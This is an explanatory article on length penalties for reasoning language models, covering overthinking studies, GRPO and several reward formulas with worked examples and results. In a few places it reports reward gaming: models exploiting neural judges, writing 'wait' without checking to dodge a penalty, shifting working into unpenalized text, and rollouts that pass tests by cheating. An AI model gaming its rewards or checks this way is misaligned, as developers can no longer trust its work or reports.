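# Training language models to give shorter answers with length penalties, and whether the savings carry over to new tasks

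## Why reasoning models write too much, and how training can shorten them

A length penalty is a term in a language model's training reward that lowers the score of longer responses. Developers apply it mainly to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, hoping to get the same answers from less text. The penalty takes a few lines of code to add, but its effect on the model is harder to determine, because a response can get shorter by dropping either repetition or useful reasoning.

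Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. They write one token at a time. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the prompt and everything written so far, then the software draws one, appends it and runs the model again. The response ends when the software draws a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a hard limit on tokens. Unless it reaches that limit, the length of a response depends on probabilities the model learned in training, and further training can change them.

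A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. Ordinary models write a short one if the user asks them to work step by step. Reasoning models write long ones by default as a result of their training. OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 made this type of model familiar. The chains run to thousands of tokens and contain false starts, second attempts, checks and a lot of restatement.

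### What each token costs

Providers bill by the token, and most of the bill for a reasoning model is for the chain of thought. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, compiled 151 runs of commercial and open models on seven benchmarks. In the runs with reasoning switched on, the chain of thought accounted for a median of 94.7% of the total cost. Cost rises in proportion to the token count whatever the price per token, which varies widely. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, cost $3.60 per million tokens from a cloud provider and about 14 cents on the group's own eight-GPU server, assuming the server stays busy.

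Tokens also take time and memory. The model generates them one at a time, so at 100 tokens a second, an 8,000-token chain of thought keeps the user waiting for 80 seconds. To avoid redoing earlier work, the server stores intermediate values for every token so far in the KV cache. Arora and Zanette (2025) note in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* that this cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the total computation for attention, the operation by which each new token draws on all the earlier ones, grows with the square of the length.

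An agent calls a model many times during one task, so the same reasoning can add to the cost more than once. If the software keeps earlier chains of thought in the prompt, the tokens from one call become input to every later call.

### Reasoning past the answer

Researchers call it overthinking when a model continues past the point where more reasoning helps. Arora and Zanette asked a 7-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate the output of the larger R1, "How much is 1+1?" The model reached the answer within a few sentences but continued for more than a page, working through other approaches including binary, the number line, set theory, Python and the Peano axioms. After training with a length penalty, the same model reasoned for three sentences and answered. However, that version had the heaviest penalty they tried, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition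 problems, had fallen from 93.3% to 83.3%.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, found a response to "2 plus 3" that contained 13 separate solutions in 901 tokens, though the first solution took only 39. Across three sets of mathematics problems, when either of the two models they studied reached the right answer, its first solution was correct more than 92% of the time. The models also wrote more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones. QwQ-32B-Preview, for example, averaged 3.7 solutions on the easiest levels of MATH500 and 3.0 on the hardest.

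Huang, Xia and colleagues at Beihang University and ByteDance measured this in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026). They split each response into steps at the line breaks, found the step where the correct answer first appeared, and divided its position by the total number of steps. A ratio below 1 means that the model kept writing after it reached the answer. In the example they print, the model reached the correct answer after 500 tokens, then wrote another 452 cross-checking and rephrasing it. On MATH500, more than half of the correct responses continued past the solution for each of the three models tested. The results were about the same for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a version of it with additional reinforcement learning, and the more capable Qwen3-8B, so neither further training nor a stronger model helped much.

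The study is named SAGE, after a sampling method based on its second finding. When the researchers searched among many possible continuations and kept the chains to which the model gave the highest average probability, those chains were shorter and more often correct. On 100 MATH500 problems, accuracy rose from 84% to 92% while average length fell from 3,419 tokens to 2,609. So the model can already produce good short solutions that ordinary sampling tends to miss, which is encouraging for training models to be brief.

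However, I would not read the first-correct-step ratio as a direct measure of waste. It counts steps, which differ in length. More importantly, computing it requires the answer key, which the model does not have. The right answer may be only a candidate when it first appears, but the ratio counts later steps as redundant whether they restate the answer or run a check that would have caught an error.

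Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, test more directly whether a model could have answered correctly had it stopped earlier. They cut each chain of thought at many points, made the model answer 16 times from each point, and recorded the share of correct answers. Across six open models and four groups of benchmarks, an average of 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first reached its peak, and finishing the chain left accuracy 9 percentage points below that peak. The 9-point loss is probably too high, because the peak is the highest of many noisy scores and so tends to overstate the model's true accuracy. On MATH500, 79% of the tokens came after the peak, but finishing the chain lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, so the extra text there was mostly useless and seldom harmful.

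The same measurements show why a fixed cut-off works poorly. Two chains of thought from the same model on the same question differed by an average of 20 percentage points in the share of tokens that came after the peak. A good stopping point depends on how each attempt is going, which is a reason to train the model to stop at the right time.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Length penalties build on the procedure that produces reasoning models. This procedure needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a numerical result or coding problems with tests. The figures here come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its training, and are for R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone. Each training step has four parts.

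1. **Sample.** The current model writes several complete responses, or rollouts, to the same problem. The rollouts for one problem form a group. DeepSeek used groups of 16 and 32 problems per step, so 512 rollouts.
2. **Score.** A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek added a small formatting requirement, and avoided using a second neural network as judge because models in training learn to exploit such judges.
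3. **Compare.** Each rollout gets an advantage, a number for how much better it scored than the others in its group.
4. **Update.** The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and the tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely. A cap keeps any one update small.

The next step starts from the updated model. In 10,400 such steps, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.

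Arora and Zanette compute the advantage by the leave-one-out method, which compares each rollout with the average of the rest:

$$A(y_i, x) = R(y_i, x) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(y_j, x)$$

Here *x* is the problem, *y<sub>i</sub>* is one of *n* rollouts and *R* is the reward. Suppose six of eight rollouts are correct. For a correct one, the other seven have an average reward of 5/7, so its advantage is 1 − 5/7, or about 0.29. For a wrong one, the other seven average 6/7, so its advantage is 0 − 6/7, or about −0.86. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

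GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm DeepSeek used, subtracts the whole group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that subtracting this average matches leave-one-out up to a constant factor, so the choice between them makes little difference. The division does matter, because it gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves.

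### Why correctness alone leaves length unchecked

This reward does not depend on length. In the example above, correct rollouts of 300 and 3,000 tokens both get 0.29. On an easy problem that the model always solves, both get zero, so the problem provides no training signal. Chen and colleagues found the most repetition on easy problems.

Training still changes length indirectly. If the longer rollouts in a group are right more often, the updates favour length. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily during training, which DeepSeek interpreted as the model learning to use more thinking time. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the growth to the usual form of GRPO, which divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer of 3,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 300 gets, so the model drifts towards long wrong answers. In their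 experiments, responses under GRPO kept growing even when the reward had almost stopped improving. Removing both this division and GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards curbed the growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with no loss of accuracy.

Other choices of algorithm can have the opposite effect. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO lengthened responses and GSPO, a related algorithm, shortened them in a comparison where only the loss function differed.

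The starting model matters too. In a control run with the length penalty set to zero, Arora and Zanette's 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 676 to 1,283 tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and its accuracy rose from 76% to 86%. On MATH500, the same run shortened its answers from 5,310 tokens to 3,469 with accuracy about level. They suggest this drop occurred either because the model had only imitated R1 and had never been through reinforcement learning itself, or because the training problems were too easy. Huang and colleagues saw a similar drop with plain GRPO, which took Qwen3-8B from 5,640 tokens to 4,470 on MATH500.

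So rewarding correctness does not always make models long-winded, because their length depends on side effects of the training. With a fairly strong penalty, Arora and Zanette's small model came down to 2,350 tokens on MATH500, 56% fewer than before training. But training without any penalty produced more than three fifths of that cut. Comparing a shortened model only with its starting model therefore attributes to the penalty savings that ordinary training would have delivered.

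When no program can check the answers and a learned reward model scores them instead, training can push towards longer answers much more strongly, because reward models often give long answers higher scores. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO with a learned reward model doubled Qwen3-8B's average response length on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

### What a token count measures

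Almost all of this research measures savings in tokens. *LiveK12Bench* (2026), a benchmark of school examinations, argues for this measure because each generated token takes one pass through the model and is billed as one unit. Models divide text into tokens differently, but their counts for identical inputs differed by less than 9%, while differences in reasoning style produced gaps of about five times. The 9% difference doesn't affect comparisons of one model before and after training, because the model divides text the same way both times.

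As a measure of computation the count is rougher. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) estimates the arithmetic operations for a token as

$$f(L) = 2N_{\text{active}} + 4\,n_{\text{layers}}\,n_{\text{heads}}\,d_{\text{head}}\,L$$

where *N*<sub>active</sub> is the number of parameters in use, *L* is the length of the text so far, and the other terms describe the size of the attention mechanism. The first part is fixed and the second grows as the text gets longer. Take a model with 7 billion parameters, 28 layers and 28 attention heads of width 128. By this formula its 30,000th token costs about 1.8 times as much as its 1,000th, and cutting the last third of a 30,000-token response saves 40% of the computation. Between models the count says less still, since a token from a large model can cost many times what a token from a small one does.

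The token count also doesn't measure how much each token contributes. A model uses the same amount of computation for a hard token as for an easy one at the same point in the text, and most tokens are easy. In *What Does a Token Cost?*, Du, Han and colleagues (2026) gave models of different sizes the correct text so far and tested whether they could reproduce the next token. A model with half a billion parameters reproduced 92% to 95% of tokens. They estimate that the most demanding tenth of tokens accounts for 64% to 80% of the computation the text needs. A 40% cut in tokens may therefore remove only filler from one response but a step the solution needed from another.

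Reasoning is even harder to measure in some experimental models, which do part of it in hidden numerical steps that produce no text. *Dynamic K-Head* (2026) describes one that took a single hidden step on a word problem and then wrote 28 tokens of text, including three calculations. Counting only the hidden step would make the model look far more efficient than it was, and counting only the text could do the same for a model that had moved its work into the hidden steps.

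A claim that a model reasons in 40% fewer tokens therefore raises three questions. The first is how training shortened the responses and whether accuracy fell. The second is whether responses are also shorter on kinds of tasks absent from the training data, such as coding for a model shortened on mathematics. The third is whether the missing tokens were wasted reasoning, extra words for the same reasoning, or work that the shorter response leaves undone.

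## Choosing the form of the length penalty

A developer first has to decide which tokens the penalty counts. A special tag separates the chain of thought from the answer that the user reads, and most of the tokens come before the tag. But if the penalty counts only those tokens, the model can end its chain of thought early and do the working in the answer, where tokens are not penalized, and the total may hardly fall.

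Counting the whole response closes this loophole. Arora and Zanette count the reasoning and the visible answer together, and Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, apply their target length to everything the model generates. Working can still move between the two parts. When asked for 1 + 1, Arora and Zanette's trained model reasoned far more briefly than the original model, but its visible answer set out the addition in numbered steps, which the original's had not. The whole response was still far shorter because the penalty covered both parts.

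For an agent, the number of generated tokens is a poorer measure of the time and computation a task takes. A command that starts a test suite takes a dozen tokens to write, but it may run for ten minutes and return thousands of tokens for the model to read. A developer could penalize each turn or tool call instead, but that would reward an agent for skipping a test it should have run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large open-weight model that the company Reflection built mainly for coding and agent work. Its training combined a token penalty with a separate time limit. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, roughly 2% took more than an hour, and the software discarded any that passed their deadline. A discarded rollout contributes nothing to the update, so the deadline keeps training on schedule but doesn't teach the model to finish sooner.

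### A fixed price per token

The simplest penalty subtracts an amount proportional to length:

$$R(y) = \mathbb{1}\{\text{correct}\} - c\,\frac{L(y)}{L_{\text{limit}}}$$

Here 1{correct} is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *L*(*y*) is the number of tokens in the response, *L*<sub>limit</sub> is the maximum number allowed, and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reports a run with *c* = 0.5 on a 7-billion-parameter model, for a task requiring a yes-or-no judgement about a story. The penalty shortened the responses and improved performance. The researchers expected more difficulty with long-form writing, where users ask for much of the length.

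A fixed penalty per token is easy to interpret. With *c* = 0.5 and a limit of 10,000 tokens, every thousand tokens reduces the reward by 0.05. Another 2,000 tokens of reasoning is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 10 percentage points. The weakness is that the penalty per token is the same for every problem, so the pressure to shorten is greatest on the problems most likely to need the reasoning. Halving a 600-token solution to a school problem raises the reward by 0.015, while halving a 12,000-token solution to a competition problem would raise it by twenty times as much (under a higher limit with the same penalty per token).

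Discounting, a standard device in reinforcement learning, leads to nearly the same charge. It multiplies the final reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every token the model writes first, so a correct answer after *L* tokens earns

$$\gamma^{L} \approx 1 - (1-\gamma)L$$

With γ = 0.99995, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns about 0.905, against 0.90 under the linear penalty. A wrong answer earns zero at any length. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* analyses this approach using Blackwell optimality. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it remains the best policy for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy has the highest accuracy available, and length decides only between equally accurate policies. However, a penalty small enough to guarantee this may also be too small to shorten answers much in a training run of ordinary length.

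### Measuring length against the group

Arora and Zanette avoid a fixed price by comparing each correct rollout with the other correct rollouts for the same problem:

$$R(y) = \mathbb{1}\{\text{correct}\}\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L(y) - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right)$$

The mean and standard deviation are taken over the lengths of the correct rollouts, so the fraction is how many standard deviations longer or shorter than average a rollout is. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) maps that number to between 0 and 1, and α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets the strength of the penalty. A correct rollout of average length earns 1 − α/2. Every correct rollout earns more than 1 − α, however long it is, and so scores higher than every wrong one in its group. A 12,000-token solution is penalized no more than a 600-token one if each is of typical length for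 its problem.

Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in early 2025, used the shortest and longest rollouts in the group as its reference points:

$$s_i = 0.5 - \frac{L_i - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

The length score *s<sub>i</sub>* is 0.5 for the shortest rollout and −0.5 for the longest. A correct rollout receives *s<sub>i</sub>*, and a wrong one receives the lower of *s<sub>i</sub>* and 0, so length can lower a wrong answer's reward but never raise it. Training multiplies the result by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness.

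Both formulas depend only on how long a rollout is relative to the others. Correct rollouts of 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 tokens get the same rewards as rollouts of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, whereas the linear penalty above would separate the first set by only 0.001. The pressure to shorten therefore does not fade as responses become short and similar, and neither formula sets a length at which it stops. Both are also sensitive to outliers. If three rollouts have 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 tokens and a fourth has 11,000, Kimi's formula barely distinguishes the first three, giving them 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48.

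### Whether wrong answers should pay

With the linear penalty, a wrong answer of 8,000 tokens scores lower than a wrong answer of 500. When every rollout in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only by length, so the update makes the shortest wrong answer more likely. This is undesirable on hard problems, where the model may have needed to reason for longer.

*REA-RL* (2025) raises this objection against Kimi's formula and sets the length reward to zero for every wrong answer. To protect self-checking, it also deducts reward when the number of words such as "wait", "check" and "but" per token falls below the 20th percentile of the training data. A response at half that threshold loses 0.5. This discourages the model from shortening responses by cutting self-checks, though a model could avoid the deduction by writing "wait" without checking anything.

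Some evidence favors applying the length penalty only to correct answers. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) cites experiments with an earlier method, Short-RL, in which this choice made training more stable, and describes the reason as an open question. For Beam, Reflection penalized the length of failed attempts too. If a judge model found that a rollout had passed its tests by cheating, the rollout lost its correctness reward but kept its length penalty, which gave it the same reward as a failed attempt of equal length. Penalizing the length of failed attempts is easier to justify for an agent than for a mathematics model, since an agent can spend hours on an attempt that fails.

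### Four rollouts, worked through

Suppose a model writes four rollouts for one problem. Three are correct, with 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and one is wrong. With α = 0.2, Arora and Zanette's reward works out as follows.

1. The correct rollouts have a mean length of 2,000 tokens and a standard deviation of about 816.
2. The 1,000-token rollout is 1.22 standard deviations below the mean. Since σ(−1.22) is about 0.227, its reward is 1 − 0.2 × 0.227, or 0.955.
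3. The same steps give 0.900 for the 2,000-token rollout and 0.845 for the 3,000-token one. The wrong rollout gets 0.
4. For the shortest rollout, the other three have an average reward of (0.900 + 0.845 + 0)/3 = 0.582, so its leave-one-out advantage is about 0.37.

The table gives the advantages for this and other values of α.

| α | 1,000 tokens, correct | 2,000 tokens, correct | 3,000 tokens, correct | Wrong |
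|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.23 | −0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.20 | −0.09 | −0.60 |

At α = 0.2, correctness still outweighs length, so all three correct rollouts become more likely, the shortest somewhat more than the longest. As α grows, the gap between them widens, and training pushes less strongly against the wrong answer because the correct rollouts receive less reward. Above about 0.63, the longest correct rollout has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely because of its length, even though it is correct.

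On an easier problem, where every rollout is correct, training discourages the longest solution however small α is. Without the wrong rollout, the remaining three have advantages of 0.08, 0 and −0.08 at α = 0.2, with the negative one going to the 3,000-token solution. If there were no penalty, all three advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from this group. When only one rollout is correct, there is no other correct solution to compare its length with. The penalty therefore acts mostly on problems the model already solves, which is where the repetition is worst. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards can make this effect far stronger than α suggests, and Arora and Zanette leave it out.

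### What the two propositions prove

Arora and Zanette support their reward with two propositions: the model that maximises it has an accuracy of 100%, and its average response to each problem is no longer than any correct response. This model therefore always gives a shortest correct response.

Both proofs assume that the model can assign any probabilities to a finite list of possible responses, separately for each problem, and that every list contains at least one correct response. The first proof uses the fact that a wrong response earns 0 and a correct one earns more than 0. Moving probability from wrong responses to correct ones therefore always raises the average reward, so the model with the highest average reward gives wrong responses no probability.

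For the second proposition, they suppose that the best model's responses are longer on average than some correct response, and argue that always giving that response would earn more. The printed argument has a gap, because a lower average length doesn't guarantee a lower average penalty when the penalty is a curved function of length. Comparing the model with the *shortest* correct response fixes this, since no correct response has a lower penalty. The proposition holds if the penalty rises strictly with length and α is above zero.

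The proof's assumptions are harder to accept. A real model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that shortens one solution changes the others. More seriously, the proof leaves out the reason for a chain of thought, which is that writing out the steps makes a correct answer more likely. The proof assumes the model can give any response any probability, so its ideal model answers a competition problem with the bare number, as if from a table of memorised answers. It therefore doesn't show how much working a model needs when it has to find the answer.

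When accuracy depends on length, a less accurate method can earn a higher average reward. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 93% of the time with a 3,000-token method and 85% of the time with a 1,000-token method. With the rewards from the example above, the long method earns 0.93 × 0.845 = 0.79 on average and the short one earns 0.85 × 0.955 = 0.81. Training would favour the short method and lower accuracy by 8 percentage points.

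The theorem also requires a fixed function of length. As Arora and Zanette acknowledge, the training reward instead uses a mean and standard deviation computed from the model's current rollouts, and these change during training. If all the correct rollouts for a problem have the same length, each earns 1 − α/2, whether that length is 300 tokens or 30,000, so the reward does not favour a brief model over a long-winded one. Responses get shorter because each update favours the shorter members of the current group, and the next group starts from there. The propositions do not describe this process or where it ends.

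### What the reward did to a 7-billion-parameter model

The case for the reward therefore rests on experiments. Arora and Zanette trained on 3,200 mathematics problems for 100 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. The revised version of their paper repeats each run with three random seeds, so its figures differ slightly from those first published. These are the average token counts and accuracies for the 7-billion-parameter model.

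| | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4,086; 93.2% | 12,837; 56.3% | 1,547; 92.0% |
| α = 0 | 3,416; 92.7% | 11,800; 54.1% | 1,271; 92.6% |
| α = 0.1 | 2,568; 91.0% | 10,802; 53.0% | 528; 90.3% |
| α = 0.2 | 2,121; 89.1% | 9,410; 52.3% | 263; 87.2% |
| α = 0.4 | 1,678; 84.4% | 8,798; 49.9% | 133; 83.6% |

At α = 0.1, responses on MATH500 were about 37% shorter, and accuracy fell by 2.2 points. At α = 0.2, the model used 27% fewer tokens on AIME and 83% fewer on GSM8K. The same α therefore shortened responses to easy problems much more than responses to hard ones, even though the formula includes no measure of difficulty.

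Arora and Zanette attribute this to the spread of response lengths. The standard deviation was 36% of the mean on GSM8K but 25% on AIME. The reward measures length in standard deviations, so the same bonus corresponds to a larger percentage reduction in length on GSM8K. Easy problems also produce more correct rollouts, which probably contributes because each one adds a comparison.

Accuracy fell even on easy problems, where the saving was larger. At α = 0.2, it fell by 4.8 points on GSM8K, raising the error rate from 8.0% to 12.8%, and by 4.0 points on AIME. The lighter penalty had already removed two thirds of the tokens on GSM8K, with a loss of 1.7 points. Going from 528 tokens to 263 lowered accuracy by another 3.1 points, which suggests that the second cut removed working that the model needed. The AIME figures are less certain because that test has only 30 problems.

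Compared with the control run with α = 0, a penalty of α = 0.1 saves 25% on MATH500, while α = 0.2 saves 20% on AIME and 79% on GSM8K. The revised paper also better explains why responses shrank in these control runs. The training software divided each rollout's contribution by its length, as GRPO usually does, which favours short correct answers over long ones. Without that division, MATH500 responses grew by 2% instead of shrinking by 17%. GSM8K responses still shrank by 12%, so the division explains most but not all of the shrinkage.

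### Asking for a length

The coefficient α shortens a model's answers but doesn't set a specific length. Prompting these models for a specific length doesn't work. Arora and Zanette told the 7-billion-parameter model, before training it with the penalty, to answer MATH500 problems in fewer than 256 tokens, and it used 3,435 on average. When told to use fewer than 4,096, it averaged 3,815.

A model can learn to follow such a request if meeting it is part of the reward. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, append "Think for *n* tokens" to each training problem, with *n* drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward for their first model, L1-Exact, is

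$$R = \mathbb{1}\{\text{correct}\} - \alpha\,|n - L(y)|, \qquad \alpha = 0.0003$$

A response that misses the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction loses 0.3 from its score. The penalty also applies to wrong answers, and a correct answer more than 3,333 tokens off target scores below a wrong answer that hits it. L1-Exact also has to reach the target length, because the formula penalises a 500-token solution when the prompt asks for 2,000.

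Their second model, L1-Max, treats the number as a ceiling:

$$R = \mathbb{1}\{\text{correct}\}\cdot\text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n - L(y)) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly on budget gets a reward of 0.5. The reward rises slightly with each token saved, reaching 1 at 1,667 tokens under budget, and falls slightly with each extra token, reaching 0 at 1,667 tokens over, the same reward as a wrong answer. With a hard cut-off instead, a group of rollouts that all ran over budget would all score zero, and the model would learn nothing from them.

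Aggarwal and Welleck trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 700 steps on the first reward, then for 120 more on the second. On mathematics, average length came within about 3% of the requested length. Long and short misses cancel in that average, so a single response can be further off. L1-Exact scored about 1% below a model trained with the same 4,000-token context and no length reward. L1-Max matched that model, sometimes using half the tokens of L1-Exact. Both scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher, at budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, than a method that inserts words to force the model to stop or continue.

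### A price that adjusts itself

In the methods so far a developer picks the coefficient by trial and error and keeps it throughout training. LEASH starts from a target length instead and lets the coefficient follow. Li and colleagues state the problem as maximising accuracy on condition that the average response is no longer than a target *L<sub>t</sub>*. They handle the condition with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard device in optimisation that acts as a price for breaking a constraint. Each training step updates the model first and then the price:

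$$R = \text{clip}\!\left(r - \lambda \max\!\left(0, \tfrac{L(y)}{L_t} - 1\right),\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\!\left(\lambda + \eta\left(\tfrac{\bar{L}}{L_t} - 1\right),\, \lambda_{\min},\, \lambda_{\max}\right)$$

Here *r* is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, *L̄* is the average length in the batch, and η is a small step size. With a target of 4,000 tokens, λ started at 0.1 and η was 0.005. With these settings, λ rises quickly while responses are far too long and falls slowly once they are short enough. If responses average 16,000 tokens, λ rises by 0.015 in one step. If they later average 3,000, it falls by only about 0.001.

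Li and colleagues' reward follows the textbook Lagrangian, except that it penalizes only tokens over the target. The textbook version would also add reward for every token under the target, which would encourage needlessly short answers. Clipping the reward at −1 has a useful side effect. Wrong answers already score −1, so in practice the length penalty lowers the reward only for correct answers.

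On four sets of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way used 62.7% fewer tokens than before training and gained 0.8 points of accuracy. With λ fixed at 0.1, it used 57.8% fewer and lost 1.6 points. A higher fixed λ might have done as well as the adaptive one, since 0.1 was the only fixed value tested and the adaptive λ rose above it during the first 150 steps. With a 4-billion-parameter model and an 8,000-token target, the two versions reached 70.1% and 69.9% accuracy with answers of nearly identical length. Adapting λ may help developers more by saving trial runs than by improving the final model.

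Responses can also exceed the target on test problems. The smaller model's responses averaged 5,873 tokens there, well above the target of 4,000, because the constraint applies to the average over the training set.

### The same rollouts under each formula

The table applies all of these rewards to the three correct rollouts from the earlier example, with the wrong rollout set at 3,000 tokens. L1 and LEASH have a target of 2,000 tokens. The rows use different scales, so values can be compared only within a row.

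| Reward | 1,000, correct | 2,000, correct | 3,000, correct | 3,000, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0.05 per thousand tokens | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | 0.955 | 0.900 | 0.845 | 0 |
| Kimi k1.5, weight 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| L1-Exact | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| L1-Max | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| LEASH, λ = 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 | −1.0 |

The first two rows are nearly the same for this group, but they would differ more if all the lengths doubled. LEASH is the mildest here because it doesn't distinguish between rollouts that meet the target. It suits a developer who wants to keep answers within a length budget but doesn't care about making them even shorter.

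The choice of formula may matter less than this variety suggests. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used only truncation, the simplest penalty available, and reports cutting output by more than 70% with better accuracy than earlier methods. It attributes the usual loss of accuracy to poor optimisation rather than to overly simple penalties. This is a reason for caution when comparing published methods, which often differ in training algorithm, data and starting model as well as in the penalty. For example, *LEASH* compares its method with L1, whose starting model had already been through a round of reinforcement learning that the model in the LEASH runs had not.

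### When answers are better or worse instead of right or wrong

All of the formulas above rely on a clear gap between correct and incorrect answers. For open-ended requests such as advice or creative writing, a learned reward model gives each response a graded score. The scores within a group may be so close together that a length term of ordinary size can change the ranking.

If four responses have quality scores of 0.70, 0.68, 0.62 and 0.60, the average is 0.65 and the first two have positive advantages. Adding a brevity bonus of 0.10 to the last two, which are short, raises the average to 0.70. The second response is now below average and the third is above it, so training discourages a better response and encourages a worse one, even though the second response's reward did not change.

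Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often this happens by applying one existing method, which rescales quality scores by length, to stored groups of responses. The method reversed the sign of 11.7% of advantages with graded scores, but only 0.3% when they first reduced the same scores to pass or fail.

Their alternative calculates advantages from quality alone, then adds a bonus for short responses. A response gets the bonus only if its advantage is positive and it is shorter than the average response with a positive advantage. The bonus is larger when those responses are close in quality and smaller when one is clearly better. It never changes the sign of an advantage or rewards a short, poor response.

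On Qwen3-4B, training for quality alone raised the average score on three benchmarks from 20.5 to 32.0, with responses of 4,207 tokens. The new method scored 32.3 with 2,845 tokens, while two existing methods scored about 29 at similar lengths. The new method used 32% fewer tokens than the model trained for quality alone, which had grown more verbose in training, and 25% fewer than the original model.

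### Teaching one model several effort settings

Arora and Zanette's approach produces a separate model for each value of α. Commercial models now let the user choose the level of reasoning effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, each offer five or six levels (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*). One way to train such a model is to put the setting in the prompt and make the reward depend on it, as L1 does with its token counts.

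The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes applying L1 directly to a larger model. The developers replaced L1's random targets with five fixed budgets between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens so that the model would learn them faster. They trained for about 300 steps with the exact-length reward, which taught the model to control its length, and then for about 100 steps with the ceiling, which taught it to use fewer tokens than the budget where it could.

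Beam's training combines an effort setting with a linear length penalty. The input to each rollout includes an effort value, which limits how much the model may write. If a rollout reaches that limit, the software stops it and it gets no reward for correctness. Among rollouts with the same correctness reward, the linear penalty gives shorter ones a higher total reward. Training across many problems and effort values teaches the model to adjust how much work it does to the effort value.

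The budget and the linear penalty serve different purposes. With only a budget, a solution that just fit would score the same as one that used a tenth of the budget. With only a linear penalty at a fixed rate, the effort value would not affect the reward, so training would give the model no reason to respond to it.

Reflection tested the trained model on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, at several effort settings. The model solved more tasks at a similar output length than it had before reinforcement learning, and it needed fewer tokens to solve the same number. It also made better use of large budgets. At an effort value of 512, the share of tasks it solved on the first attempt rose from 35% about four fifths of the way through the run to 41% at the end. Some of that gain may come from harder software tasks that Reflection added in between. All the checkpoints come from one run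 with the penalty on, so they show that a model can become more capable while its answers get shorter, but not how much of the shortening the penalty caused.

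## Deciding which problems and which steps to shorten

A length penalty that treats all problems alike lowers accuracy most on hard ones. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, compares several penalties on Qwen3-8B. Kimi's penalty shortened responses by 64% on MATH500 and 57% on the harder AIME 2025. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on MATH500, from 93.6% to 92.2%, but by 18.3 points on AIME 2025, from 68.5% to 50.2%.

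Answers to hard problems probably contain less unnecessary text, so cutting them by the same percentage removes more of the reasoning they need. On problems the model mostly gets wrong, Kimi's formula also favours short wrong answers over long ones. A model that learns to stop early on easy problems can also start doing so on hard ones.

### Charging more where the model usually succeeds

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, make the price of a token depend on the pass rate, the share of a group's rollouts that are correct. Their Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) gives each rollout the reward

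$$R(y) = \mathbb{1}\{\text{correct}\} - \beta\,L(y)\,\max\!\left(p,\ \tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

where *p* is the pass rate, *K* is the number of rollouts and β sets the strength. With 16 rollouts, a token costs 16 times as much on a problem the model always solves as on one it solves once or never. Wrong rollouts pay too.

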